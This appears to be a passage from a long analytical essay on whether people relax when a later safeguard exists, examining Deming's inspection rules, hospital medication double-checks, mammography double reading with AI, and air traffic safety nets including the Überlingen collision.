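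Deming also claims that having two people inspect everything, as factories usually do it, is less reliable than having one. For this to be true, the inspectors would have to relax a great deal. Suppose one inspector working alone catches 80% of defects. Two inspectors who miss defects independently would together catch fewer than that only if each caught less than about 55%. In the chemical-plant simulation in Berlin, people with a partner did about 25% fewer checks. A fall of that size would take each inspector from 80% to 60%, and the pair would still catch 84%. Bertović tested people who expected a partner to inspect after them and found no significant decline.

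Deming supported some kinds of double-checking. For critical calculations in a bank, he recommended a blinded check, in which two people work separately from a clean copy of the original, without seeing each other's methods or results, and a machine compares their answers. If each makes one error in 1,000, he expected fewer than one in a million to get through, because both would have to make the same mistake. Even if each became ten times as careless, the same reasoning would give at most one in 10,000, which is better than one careful person working alone. Both people could still make the same mistake for a shared reason, such as misreading an unclear 8 as a 5, so Deming told them to set aside any document with an unclear figure.

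Deming's remarks about managers come closer to describing upstream relaxation than his stories about inspectors do. He complains that managers often set up a quality control department, assume they have solved the problem and forget about it. An engineer at a television manufacturer told him that he had not at first needed statistical quality control because he inspected everything. The engineer was giving a later check as his reason for doing without an earlier precaution. This is only testimony, because Deming doesn't report how many defects the engineer's production lines made with and without the inspection.

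### Inspect everything or nothing

Deming accepted that factories sometimes need to inspect the parts they receive, and he gave a rule for deciding when. Let *p* be the share of parts that are defective, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂ the cost of letting a defective part into production, where it makes the assembled product fail. Inspecting a part costs *k*₁ and saves *pk*₂ on average. The factory should therefore inspect every part if *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if *p* is smaller.

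When a supplier's process is stable, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. Each part has the same chance of being defective, so if one is worth inspecting, they all are. Sampling does not help, because a sample gives no information about the rest of the batch. When quality varies unpredictably, samples become useful, and Deming recommends a different rule.

One of Deming's clients bought metal rods and coated them. Inspecting a rod cost 7 cents, and a defective rod that went undetected caused an average loss of $15, so the break-even defect rate was about 0.47%. About 1% of the rods were defective, so Deming advised inspecting them all. That would cost 7.07 cents for each good rod, including the inspection of replacements for rejected rods. Without inspection, defects would cost an average of 15 cents a rod.

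In the calculation, the defect rate stays at 1% whatever the factory does. Suppose instead that the supplier has grown careless because he knows the factory will catch his mistakes, and that without inspection only 0.4% of his rods would be defective.

| Share defective | Cost per rod, inspecting all | Cost per rod, inspecting none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.07 cents | 15 cents |
| 0.4% | 7.03 cents | 6 cents |

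The factory would do best to stop inspecting and pay 6 cents a rod. But as long as it inspects, it sees a defect rate of 1% and continues under the rule, so it would never discover that stopping is cheaper. The factory could make the opposite mistake if inspection is what keeps the supplier careful. It would see a rate of 0.4%, stop inspecting to save a cent a rod, and then pay 15 cents a rod when the rate rose to 1%. To use the rule safely, a manager has to know what the defect rate would be under the other policy.

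The rule also depends on the check working. Deming applies it to a bank where reviewing a transaction costs 25 cents, correcting an error later costs $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 contains an error. The break-even error rate is one in 2,000, so under the rule the bank should review every transaction. But Deming adds that a reviewer may find only half the errors. At an error rate of one in 1,000, review would then save an average of 25 cents per transaction, which only covers its cost.

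When Deming advises a factory not to inspect incoming parts, he assumes that it will test every finished product before shipping. At the television manufacturer, only one or two circuits in 10,000 were defective. Testing a circuit on arrival cost 30 cents, and replacing a bad one at the end of the line cost $30. Deming calculated that the early tests wasted nearly 30 cents a circuit, or almost a tenth of the cost of making a set with 60 circuits. A factory that drops these tests because it knows the final test will catch the few bad circuits is taking less care early on for a good reason. Unlike a clerk who starts to skim, it has also calculated what relying on the later check will cost.

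### Building quality in

Instead of sorting finished products, a factory can monitor the process that makes them. Deming's main tool for this was the control chart, on which workers plot measurements or defect counts over time against limits calculated from the ordinary variation of the process. A point outside these limits suggests that something specific has gone wrong, while variation within them usually comes from the system as a whole.

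In one of Deming's examples, 11 welders each made 5,000 welds and averaged 9.55 defects. Only one welder, with 24 defects, was above the upper control limit of 19. That welder needed individual attention, but the cause might have been poor eyesight, faulty equipment or more difficult material. The others had between 3 and 15 defects. Deming thought management would have to change the equipment, materials or training to improve their results.

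If most defects come from the system, workers have little effect on the number of defects, whether they relax because an inspector will check their work or take more care because they fear the inspector. This is in tension with the argument about divided responsibility. The two are easier to reconcile for proofreading, where careful reading is most of the job, and for managers, who choose the machines and materials. Inspection could make a factory's process worse without making any worker less careful, if managers stopped spending money on the process because inspectors kept bad products from reaching customers.

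Deming did not think it was enough to send errors back to the people who made them. One television manufacturer showed each production group a screen listing the faults it had introduced the day before, which he called useless and frustrating. A group that sees 9 faults one day and 12 the next cannot tell from those counts whether its work has changed. Deming (1971) wrote in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* that quality may be everybody's job, but people need statistical rules to know when to act. He wanted workers to learn to keep simple control charts so that they could see when their own work had changed.

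Workers also need permission to stop. Deming retells a conversation in which a repairman warned his foreman that a machine bearing was about to fail. The foreman refused to stop because a shipment had to go out that day. The bearing seized before they finished the order, and the factory lost four days waiting for a new shaft. The foreman's superiors judged him by the number of parts he produced, so he had little reason to prevent the breakdown.

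When defects are very rare, measuring the process can reveal a problem that final inspection would miss. If one part in 5,000 is defective, inspectors have to examine 80,000 parts to find about 16 bad ones, and their estimate of the defect rate is still uncertain by about 25%. A factory that measures 25 samples of four parts a day can see when the process begins to drift, and can hold back the run until someone finds the cause.

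To learn whether inspection had been making workers or managers careless, a plant would have to cut inspection, change nothing else and count the defects made at the source. But Deming advised companies to change almost everything else too. He reports that quality in Japan improved quickly after 1950, but companies there were also training engineers in statistics, redesigning products and working with suppliers to improve materials. Baudin (2012) writes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that in the 1980s all the major car and car-parts companies shifted the main purpose of their inspections from removing bad units to controlling the process and learning from it. Better processes could therefore explain a fall in defects even if nobody had ever relied on the inspectors.

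### Why final inspection survives

Baudin, a manufacturing consultant, notes that hardly anyone now argues against building quality in, yet even the best car makers test every engine before assembly and have people check the paintwork. For some products, sorting is the only known way to get good ones. Makers of lead shot pour molten lead through a sieve, roll the solid drops down chutes to find the round ones, and remelt the rest. Deming himself made an exception for complex integrated circuits and accepted that a factory might inspect every unit of certain car axle parts for safety.

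Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology in a manufacturing department, applied Deming's rule to several factory cases. Where the rule called for inspecting everything, doing so had saved money. Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they no longer needed full inspection, but in several cases this had not happened after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. Inspection may have removed the pressure to improve, or the processes may simply have been hard to improve. The cases concern whether inspection paid for itself, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

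Buyers may also want inspection as assurance that equipment meets its specification. *The Inspection Paradox* (Inspectioneering, 2020), written by an inspector certified for almost 20 years, makes this argument and adds that inspection would be redundant only if a process never produced a defect. The inspector has an obvious interest in defending inspection, but a buyer often cannot see how well a supplier controls its process.

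In *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), Drury and colleagues used a mathematical model to examine the value of a second inspector. Each inspector in the model has to separate real faults from harmless irregularities, and Drury and colleagues chose the best rewards and penalties for each inspector's decisions. Two inspectors did better than one. The method of combining their decisions changed the system's performance by only 5 to 10%.

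A second inspector catches fewer faults than multiplying the two inspectors' miss rates would predict, because people detect a smaller share of faults when faults are rarer. When almost every item is good, most suspicious items are false alarms, so it makes sense for inspectors to demand stronger evidence before rejecting one, and they then miss more real faults. Suppose that 2% of items are faulty and the first inspector catches 80% of those. Only 0.4% of the items that reach the second inspector are faulty. If she also caught 80%, 0.08% would escape. If the rarity of faults reduces her share to 60%, 0.16% escape, which is twice as many but still far fewer than the 0.4% that would escape with one inspector.

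A manager who sees the second inspector finding so few defects might accuse her of loafing, when she is responding to the first inspector's good work. If the first inspector grew careless, she might reject items more readily, as the AI reviewer of financial drafts looked up more figures when faults were more common.

Deming claimed that two inspectors are less reliable than one. The result contradicts him only if real inspectors behave like those in the model. Drury and colleagues gave each inspector the incentives that suited the whole system, but in Deming's stories, people neglect the work because they trust others to do it.

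## Hospitals: medicines that pass several checks and scans that are read twice

In 2013 a nurse at a children's hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco, gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. A doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and a bar-code scan at the bedside had confirmed it. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at the university, later interviewed the staff involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*. Their accounts help show whether each of them relied on an earlier check or a later one.

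### How the order reached the patient

The boy had a rare immune disorder and took the antibiotic, Septra, regularly. According to Salber's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, the pharmacist had asked the resident doctor to change her first order to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed in 160, but the software kept the first order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. An order for 38½ tablets implies that he weighed about 38.5 kg.

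The overdose therefore began with a check that worked. The pharmacist noticed a problem and sent the order back, and the doctor made a much worse mistake while correcting it. Any correction can introduce a new error, even if everyone is as careful as before.

The software warned the doctor about the dose, and she dismissed the warning. In Health Data Management's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Health IT*, Wachter says she did not realise she was prescribing by weight. He told WHYY, in *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, that physicians get 30,000 to 40,000 such warnings a month and stop paying attention. Seegert (2015) reports in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* that many warnings concern trivial matters and that the system did not separate these from serious errors. A doctor who thinks she has just entered the dose the pharmacist wanted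 could easily mistake one more warning for a false alarm. Wachter does not suggest in these interviews that she was counting on the pharmacist to catch a mistake.

The pharmacist also received a warning and dismissed it, while sharing a cramped room with three other pharmacists and handling warnings about other patients' medicines. The interviewer in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), who had read the book, says the pharmacist reasoned that the doctor was known to be good, so the dose must belong to some new research protocol. If this summary is accurate, the pharmacist relied on an earlier safeguard, the doctor's judgement.

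A $7 million robot then collected the tablets. Wachter thinks a technician pouring them out by hand would probably have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist about the order. Replacing the technician removed this chance to catch the error, even though it didn't make anyone less careful. The hospital may not have realized it was giving up a check, because the technician's job was to fill orders.

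The last person in the chain was a young nurse working on an unfamiliar ward. She thought of asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). Wachter adds that the young nurse did not want to look foolish. She told him that the order had seemed strange, but she knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it. She also expected to learn for certain from the bar-code scan whether it was right. She scanned the first tablet, and the system prompted her to scan the rest.

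The scan could not resolve her question because it checked only that she was giving what the doctor had ordered. It would accept any dose in the order, however dangerous, so its *d* was zero for a wrong order.

The nurse trusted the doctor and pharmacist, who had checked the medicine before her. Her trust in the scanner is closer to upstream relaxation, because she already had doubts and relied on a later safeguard to settle them. But she had several other reasons not to speak up, and we cannot tell whether she would have stopped on a ward without a scanner.

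The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care. The staff spoke to Wachter after they knew the outcome, which may have changed their memories. It is also easier to admit trusting a colleague than leaving a problem for someone else to catch, so the interviews could understate how much staff relied on later checks.

### When two nurses check the same medicine

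Many hospitals require a second nurse to check the medicines most likely to cause serious harm. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 85% of hospitals that answered required this for intravenous medicines and 83% for children's doses.

In an independent, or blinded, double-check, the second nurse works without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, perhaps by reading out the dose and asking her to agree. If the first nurse has misread the prescription, a primed check can pass the mistake on to the nurse who is supposed to find it.

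*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that independent checks hardly ever happened in one children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses on nine wards give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

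Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| What the nurses did when policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Among these doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses had double-checked them, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. The checks also did not significantly reduce how serious the errors were. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

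The results were better when nurses chose to double-check. Policy did not require a double-check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses made one for 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a particular doubt, and her colleague may look harder because of it. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general. The checks were not randomly assigned, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

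A randomised trial suggests that a second check can find errors if people carry it out. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated emergency with two planted mistakes. Every pair told to double-check noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54% of pairs using a single check. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs caught a dose wrongly calculated from the patient's weight, compared with 9% of the single-checking pairs. With so few pairs, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

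Reviews of the wider evidence are inconclusive. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30%, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence of fewer errors with double-checking than with single-checking. Most of the studies in that review had not defined independent checking or measured how often nurses did it. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks in high-consequence industries outside of healthcare?*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) looked for better evidence in other industries. They did not find enough to show that two people generally check better than one, so hospitals cannot rely on those industries to justify confidence in double-checking.

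Comparisons between hospitals can make a check look harmful. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units about how they prepared medicines and how many errors they recorded. Of the 34 units where a second nurse checked only high-alert drugs, which are those most dangerous if misused, 24 recorded at least five errors a year. So did 8 of the 30 units where a second nurse checked everything, and 9 of the 24 where nobody did a second check. A unit that has had many errors may introduce checks because of them, and a unit that takes checking seriously may record more of its errors, so these figures don't necessarily mean that checking the dangerous drugs made nurses careless with the rest.

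By contrast, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, found that double-checking was associated with lower odds of errors that possibly or probably caused harm. This is also only an association, since hospitals choose which medicines get a second check.

### Is the first nurse less careful?

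These studies mostly count errors after both nurses have finished, so they cannot show how well the first one worked. Suppose a ward introduces a second check and the number of errors reaching patients falls by 10%. That would happen if the second nurse caught 10% of errors and the first was as careful as before, but also if the second caught half of them and the first made 80% more.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the second check is weak, the hospital could give nurses time to do it independently. But if the first nurse is relying on the second check, strengthening it might encourage her to rely on it more.

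Direct evidence shows that second checks are often weak. In a simulation in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other items. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. It adds that a record of a completed check does not mean that anyone checked independently. Almost every second check in Westbrook and colleagues' study was primed, which could explain the disappointing result without any carelessness by the first nurse.

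The evidence that the first nurse relaxes comes mainly from staff's own accounts. For *Double checking medicines*, Armitage (2008) reviewed 991 reports of drug errors at a hospital in northern England and interviewed 40 health professionals. Thirty-four talked at length about double-checking, and the main problems they raised included reduced responsibility, deference to authority, lack of time and checking without thinking. But either the first or the second checker could feel less responsible. Likewise, a junior nurse may defer to a senior one who checks before or after her.

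*Double checking* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016) draws on 85 interviews with hospital staff. It reports that people trusted double checking as a safeguard in its own right, and that the procedure could discourage the reporting of near misses. If nobody reports a dose that the second nurse corrects, the first nurse's *z* is low, which gives her a reason to relax. But the interviews do not include a count of the first nurse's mistakes, so they cannot show that she made more.

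To find out, a hospital would have to record each dose as the first nurse prepared it, before anyone else checked it. Many hospitals already keep this kind of record for breast screening.

### Mammograms read by two radiologists

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists examine each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel usually decides, a step called arbitration. Programmes that store each reader's decision separately can identify the cancers that the first reader missed and the second caught.

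*Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) combined earlier studies and found that double reading with arbitration increased the odds of detecting a cancer by about 8% and reduced the odds of a recall by about 6%. A second reader seems to help in mammography, whereas a second nurse checking medicines does not seem to help on average.

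Studies of double reading commonly use the first reader's decisions as a stand-in for single reading. The first reader knew that a colleague would also read the scan, so any relaxation is already in the baseline. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, but finds only 75 when she expects a second reader, and the two together find 88. Comparing 88 with 75 would suggest that the second reading added 13 cancers, although the programme gained only eight over the radiologist working alone. The study would produce the same data if she had not relaxed and would have found only 75 alone.

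Recall rates are also hard to interpret. A first reader may recall more women because she knows that others can overrule her at arbitration. She would then raise more false alarms and might also find more cancers. This would divide the work differently, but she would not necessarily be paying less attention. If she found fewer cancers but raised no fewer false alarms, that would be better evidence that she was reading less carefully.

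Research on how readers influence each other has concentrated on the second reader. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2022) analysed the screening of about 1.1 million women in England. Some centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision and others hid it. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader was more likely to agree if the decision was visible. Where it was hidden, the odds of a recall overall were 8% lower, with no clear difference in cancers found. These results resemble those of blinded checks in the laboratory. They show that radiologists respond to an earlier decision, but not how they respond to knowing that another reader will decide after them.

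The evidence on computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a scan, is more worrying. American radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram unaided and then look at the marks, so the software was a later check. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without the software. Radiologists identified 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without. Among the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both ways, the odds of identifying a cancer were 47% lower with the software.

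If the software caused that drop, the offset was more than 100%, and patients would have been better off without the check. Radiologists may have looked less closely the first time because they expected the marks to show them anything they missed. Or they may have read carefully, seen no mark on a doubtful area and dismissed a correct suspicion. The study recorded only their final decisions, so we can't tell which happened. The software also wasn't assigned at random, and even a radiologist who read both with and without it may have done so at different clinics or in different years. The estimate for these 107 radiologists is also imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be as small as 3%.

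### AI as a later check on radiologists

More recent AI systems find cancers much better than that software did, and some of them check scans after the radiologist has read them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on one such system in Germany, in a study of 463,094 women and 119 radiologists. When a radiologist judged a mammogram clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the system displayed a warning so that the radiologist would look again. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was about the same.

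The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists would have missed some of these cancers even without a warning system to rely on, but they might have found others unaided if they had not known that a warning would follow. The count includes both, so it is a poor measure of what the check adds. The overall detection rate is more reassuring, because it should not have risen if radiologists had relaxed enough to cancel the benefit. But radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the system also labelled many scans as normal before they looked. The comparison therefore combines the effects of the earlier label and the later warning, and may still reflect differences between the women in each group.

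In a Korean study with a simpler sequence, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025) had radiologists read scans from 24,543 women and record a decision first without AI and then with it. The radiologists found 123 cancers without AI and 140 with it, an increase of about 14%. Differences between patients cannot explain the gain, because the same radiologist read each scan both times. But the radiologists knew when making their first decision that they would soon see the AI's opinion, which may have made them less careful. If, for example, they would have found 130 cancers without expecting AI help, the true gain would be 10 rather than 17.

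The largest randomised trial, MASAI in Sweden, tested a different arrangement. The AI rated more than 50,000 women's mammograms before any radiologist saw them, then sent most to one reader and those with the highest risk to two. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in the trial's final results, published in 2026, that this approach found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading. Radiologists might take more care over a scan when they know nobody will read it after them, which would be the reverse of upstream relaxation. The trial could not isolate this effect because the radiologists also saw the AI's risk score and marks.

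None of these three trials measured whether the first reader's behavior had changed. That would require comparing radiologists' initial decisions on similar scans when they expected a later check and when they did not. The German and Korean results make it unlikely that relaxation wiped out the benefit of AI, but it could still have reduced the benefit.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how doctors' performance changed after clinics in Poland introduced an AI system that works alongside them, highlighting possible growths on live video of the bowel. The study looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could account for some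 of the fall. But the doctors knew that the AI was off, so they could not have been relying on it to catch what they missed. If the AI did cause the fall, they had lost some skill or picked up a habit of looking less closely.

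## Air traffic control: conflict alerts and collision avoidance as the last defence

In air traffic control, as in the German mammography programme, a machine checks work that a person has already done. Controllers keep aircraft apart, and automatic systems step in if a controller fails to. This arrangement can show whether skilled people take less care when they know they have a backup, but not how well people check machines, because it is the reverse of adding human review to an automated system. The automatic systems also don't check less carefully because a controller has already done the work, which rules out one effect that could be mistaken for controllers taking less care.

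Four layers keep aircraft apart. The first is planning, which at the Swiss control centre in Zurich in 2002 was the job of a controller who compared flight details printed on paper strips and warned a colleague if two aircraft would cross too close together. That colleague was the second layer, watching the radar and giving pilots instructions. Aircraft normally had to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or, at airliners' cruising altitudes, 1,000 feet apart vertically.

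The third layer is the short-term conflict alert, a computer program on the ground that follows aircraft by radar and warns the controller when two of them are too close or soon will be. The *Guidelines for Short Term Conflict Alert* (2017), from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation, describe up to two minutes' warning. They justify the alert on the grounds that controllers build a mental picture of the traffic and tend to notice what fits it, so they can overlook a conflict that does not. The alert doesn't depend on that picture, although it uses much of the same equipment as the controller.

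The last layer, on board the aircraft, is the airborne collision avoidance system, which pilots usually call TCAS. It sends signals to nearby aircraft and works out their distance and height from the replies. It first alerts the crew to a conflicting aircraft. If the danger grows, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, and each pilot should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, it is a last resort whatever the separation standard, but it cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder.

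The ground alert and TCAS are both safety nets, automatic systems meant to act only when the normal means of keeping aircraft apart have failed. Controllers might watch less closely because of them. Managers might give controllers more aircraft or fewer colleagues, which would be overcompensation in Sagan's sense. The rules address both possibilities.

### Rules against counting on the safety nets

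The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, requires controllers to treat aircraft the same whether or not they have TCAS. Under the rule, as given in *ACAS: Guidance for Controllers* (2013), the procedures controllers use to separate aircraft or pass on traffic information "shall exclude consideration of aircraft capabilities dependent on the TCAS equipment".

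Without this rule, a controller who knew that two aircraft carried TCAS might let them pass closer together, using up the protection it provides before anything had gone wrong. The rule works well for decisions that leave a record, such as how far apart to keep two aircraft. It works less well for attention, because a supervisor can't easily tell that a controller is looking at one part of the screen less often than before.

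EUROCONTROL proposes that managers adopt a policy for the ground alert under which "its presence is ignored when calculating sector capacity". A sector is the block of airspace that one team controls, and its capacity is the amount of traffic the team can accept. Under this policy, a provider could not use the alert to justify sending the team more flights. The benefits office had no such rule when it extended its system to 50,000 claims.

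Providers use better equipment to handle more traffic. In its guidelines, EUROCONTROL distinguishes safety nets from decision support tools, which may change how controllers work and allow them to accept more aircraft. This makes the choice to add capacity visible, because a manager has to justify it with a tool meant for that purpose. But the guidelines are advisory, so a provider can ignore them.

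EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010) also names risk compensation as a danger, which is unusual for a regulator. It warns that controllers may unconsciously rely too much on alerts, especially when traffic is heavy, because the alerts always seem to arrive in time. It recommends that providers explain risk compensation to controllers, record cases in which a controller used alerts as a routine way to keep aircraft apart, and discuss those cases with the controller soon afterwards.

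These precautions are based on analogy. The document cites Wilde and research on roads and sport, but gives no measurements of controllers. It also calls risk homeostasis the scientific name for risk compensation, although homeostasis, Wilde's theory, is a much stronger claim. Another EUROCONTROL publication, *Eurocontrol Safety Nets* (2017), acknowledges that safety nets "can sometimes be taken for granted", but it says this to persuade organisations to keep improving them, not to warn about inattentive controllers.

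### Whether a safety net counts towards the target

Regulators set a target level of safety, a maximum acceptable risk of an accident, and providers must show that their systems meet it. Suppose the target allows one collision in 100 million flights, and the safety nets prevent nine out of ten collisions that would otherwise happen. A provider that counts the nets toward the target could meet it even if its planning and monitoring alone would allow ten collisions in 100 million flights. If the nets then failed unnoticed, the risk would be ten times the target.

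A provider that leaves safety nets out of its risk calculation has to reach a risk of one in 100 million without them. The nets then reduce the actual risk to one in a billion. This is safer than counting them, but it may require more staff or fewer flights, and the calculated risk is ten times the actual risk.

EUROCONTROL's regulators originally chose to leave safety nets, such as conflict alerts and collision avoidance systems, out of risk assessments. Brooker (2004) called that policy invalid in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets and Risk Assessment is Wrong*. Leaving out a safeguard that works arguably gives a false picture of where the danger lies, and might lead a provider to spend money on a part of the system that is already safe. But counting the nets gives the provider a reason to accept weaker work at the stages before them.

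In 2010 EUROCONTROL replaced the policy with a compromise. Under it, providers should not rely on ground safety nets to keep aircraft apart, or use them as the only protection against a hazard, and the system should remain tolerably safe if the nets fail. But when a provider measures how safe its operations have been, it may count the nets' contribution. This makes sense because the accident record already leaves out the collisions the nets prevented, and nobody can reliably say how many there would have been.

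The compromise is less clear for systems still being designed. One numbered statement allows a safety net to form part of a combination of protections, but the explanation beneath it says that safety nets should not be used as mitigation at all. A provider that wants to count an alert as mitigation and a cautious regulator that objects could therefore both cite the same text.

### The collision at Überlingen

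On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both. Air traffic control in Zurich was handling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes in detail how each layer of defence failed.

Two controllers were on duty, but when traffic fell, one went to rest in a lounge out of earshot of the control room. Managers had tolerated this unofficial custom for years. The remaining controller handled the planning, the radar monitoring and some of the supervisor's work. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen, using a different radio frequency and a second screen with a different scale.

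Technicians were changing the computer system that night. They had switched the controller's radar display to a fallback mode, which removed the visual conflict alert, and had turned off the main telephone lines. The backup telephone had a fault, so he spent time trying to reach Friedrichshafen while the two aircraft approached each other at the same height.

The visual alert should have appeared at about 21:33, by a rough calculation from the BFU's figures. It normally came 120 seconds before two aircraft got within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. The Boeing and the Tupolev were closing at about 12 nautical miles a minute, so they passed that distance roughly 33 seconds before the collision.

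| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:13 | Technicians begin switching the display to fallback mode |
| About 21:15 | The second controller leaves to rest |
| 21:29:50 | The Boeing reaches 36,000 feet |
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew report the same height, with the aircraft 64 nautical miles apart |
| About 21:33:00 | The missing visual alert would have appeared (calculated) |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which a normal instruction to descend would preserve separation |
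| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS's instructions |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

On this estimate, the controller would have had almost 50 seconds after the alert to act before it was too late for a normal descent. The BFU likewise concluded that the alert would have drawn his attention and that an immediate instruction could then have kept the aircraft properly separated without TCAS becoming involved.

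An audible alert still worked through a separate loudspeaker, but it was due only when the aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other, at about 21:35. By then the controller had already told the Tupolev to descend, so the alert could not have replaced the warning he had lost.

The controller's instruction was late, but the BFU thought it would still have prevented the collision without TCAS. TCAS could also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed its instructions. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller saw the Tupolev going down, believed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. He did not hear the Boeing crew's report because the Airbus crew was calling at the same time.

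The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. Their operations manual described his instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional one. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, and the BFU thought pilots could take this to mean that a controller's instruction came first. ICAO's rules also left pilots room to use their judgement. Pilots shouldn't rely on TCAS before it acts, but they must obey at once when it tells them to climb or descend. The rules in 2002 did not make this duty to obey clear.

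TCAS could reverse its instructions if one crew disobeyed, but the conditions for a reversal were not met that night. Later tests suggested that a modification developed before the accident would have produced a reversal and enough vertical separation, provided the Boeing's crew responded.

### Reliance, or a loss nobody allowed for

The BFU's evidence on Überlingen fits heavy workload better than upstream relaxation, in which the controller would have relaxed because he expected an alert. He was busy with the Airbus, the faulty telephone and two screens, and he would have had the same difficulty if Zurich had never had a conflict alert.

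He also responded to the reduced protection he knew about. When the display changed, he remembered that fallback mode required 7 nautical miles between aircraft instead of 5. But he was not fully familiar with the functions that fallback mode removed, and neither were most of the Zurich controllers whom investigators interviewed. A memorandum mentioned the mode without explaining that it removed the visual alert, and the system manager's briefing did not cover the details either.

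Nobody therefore made up for the missing alert by watching more closely or keeping the second controller in the room. Überlingen is much better evidence that a safety net can be lost unnoticed than that people rely on one. It still shows how dangerous reliance could be, because a person who depends on an alert can take extra care only if told that it is off. EUROCONTROL's 2017 guidelines include a requirement to show controllers and supervisors when the alert is unavailable.

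The managers who tolerated one-person night shifts are a more plausible case of overcompensation. In May 2001 the same controller had let two aircraft get too close together while working alone. The company talked to him for half an hour and added a scale bar to the radar screens to help controllers judge distance, but it did not end the one-person night shifts. Fallback mode removed the scale bar too. The centre also turned on the audible alert only for night shifts, when fewer people were present.

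The BFU does not report that managers thought the alert made a second controller unnecessary, though they might have. It says that the custom of leaving one controller to work alone made night shifts more comfortable for the controllers, which would have been attractive even without the alert. To show overcompensation, investigators would need evidence that managers had insisted on two controllers before they had the alert, or had refused to let one work alone without it.

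### What controllers do when an alert appears

Radar recordings show ordinary work better than a single disaster does. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined aircraft tracks from before and after 497 alerts at American centres that handle traffic between airports. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course or height, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

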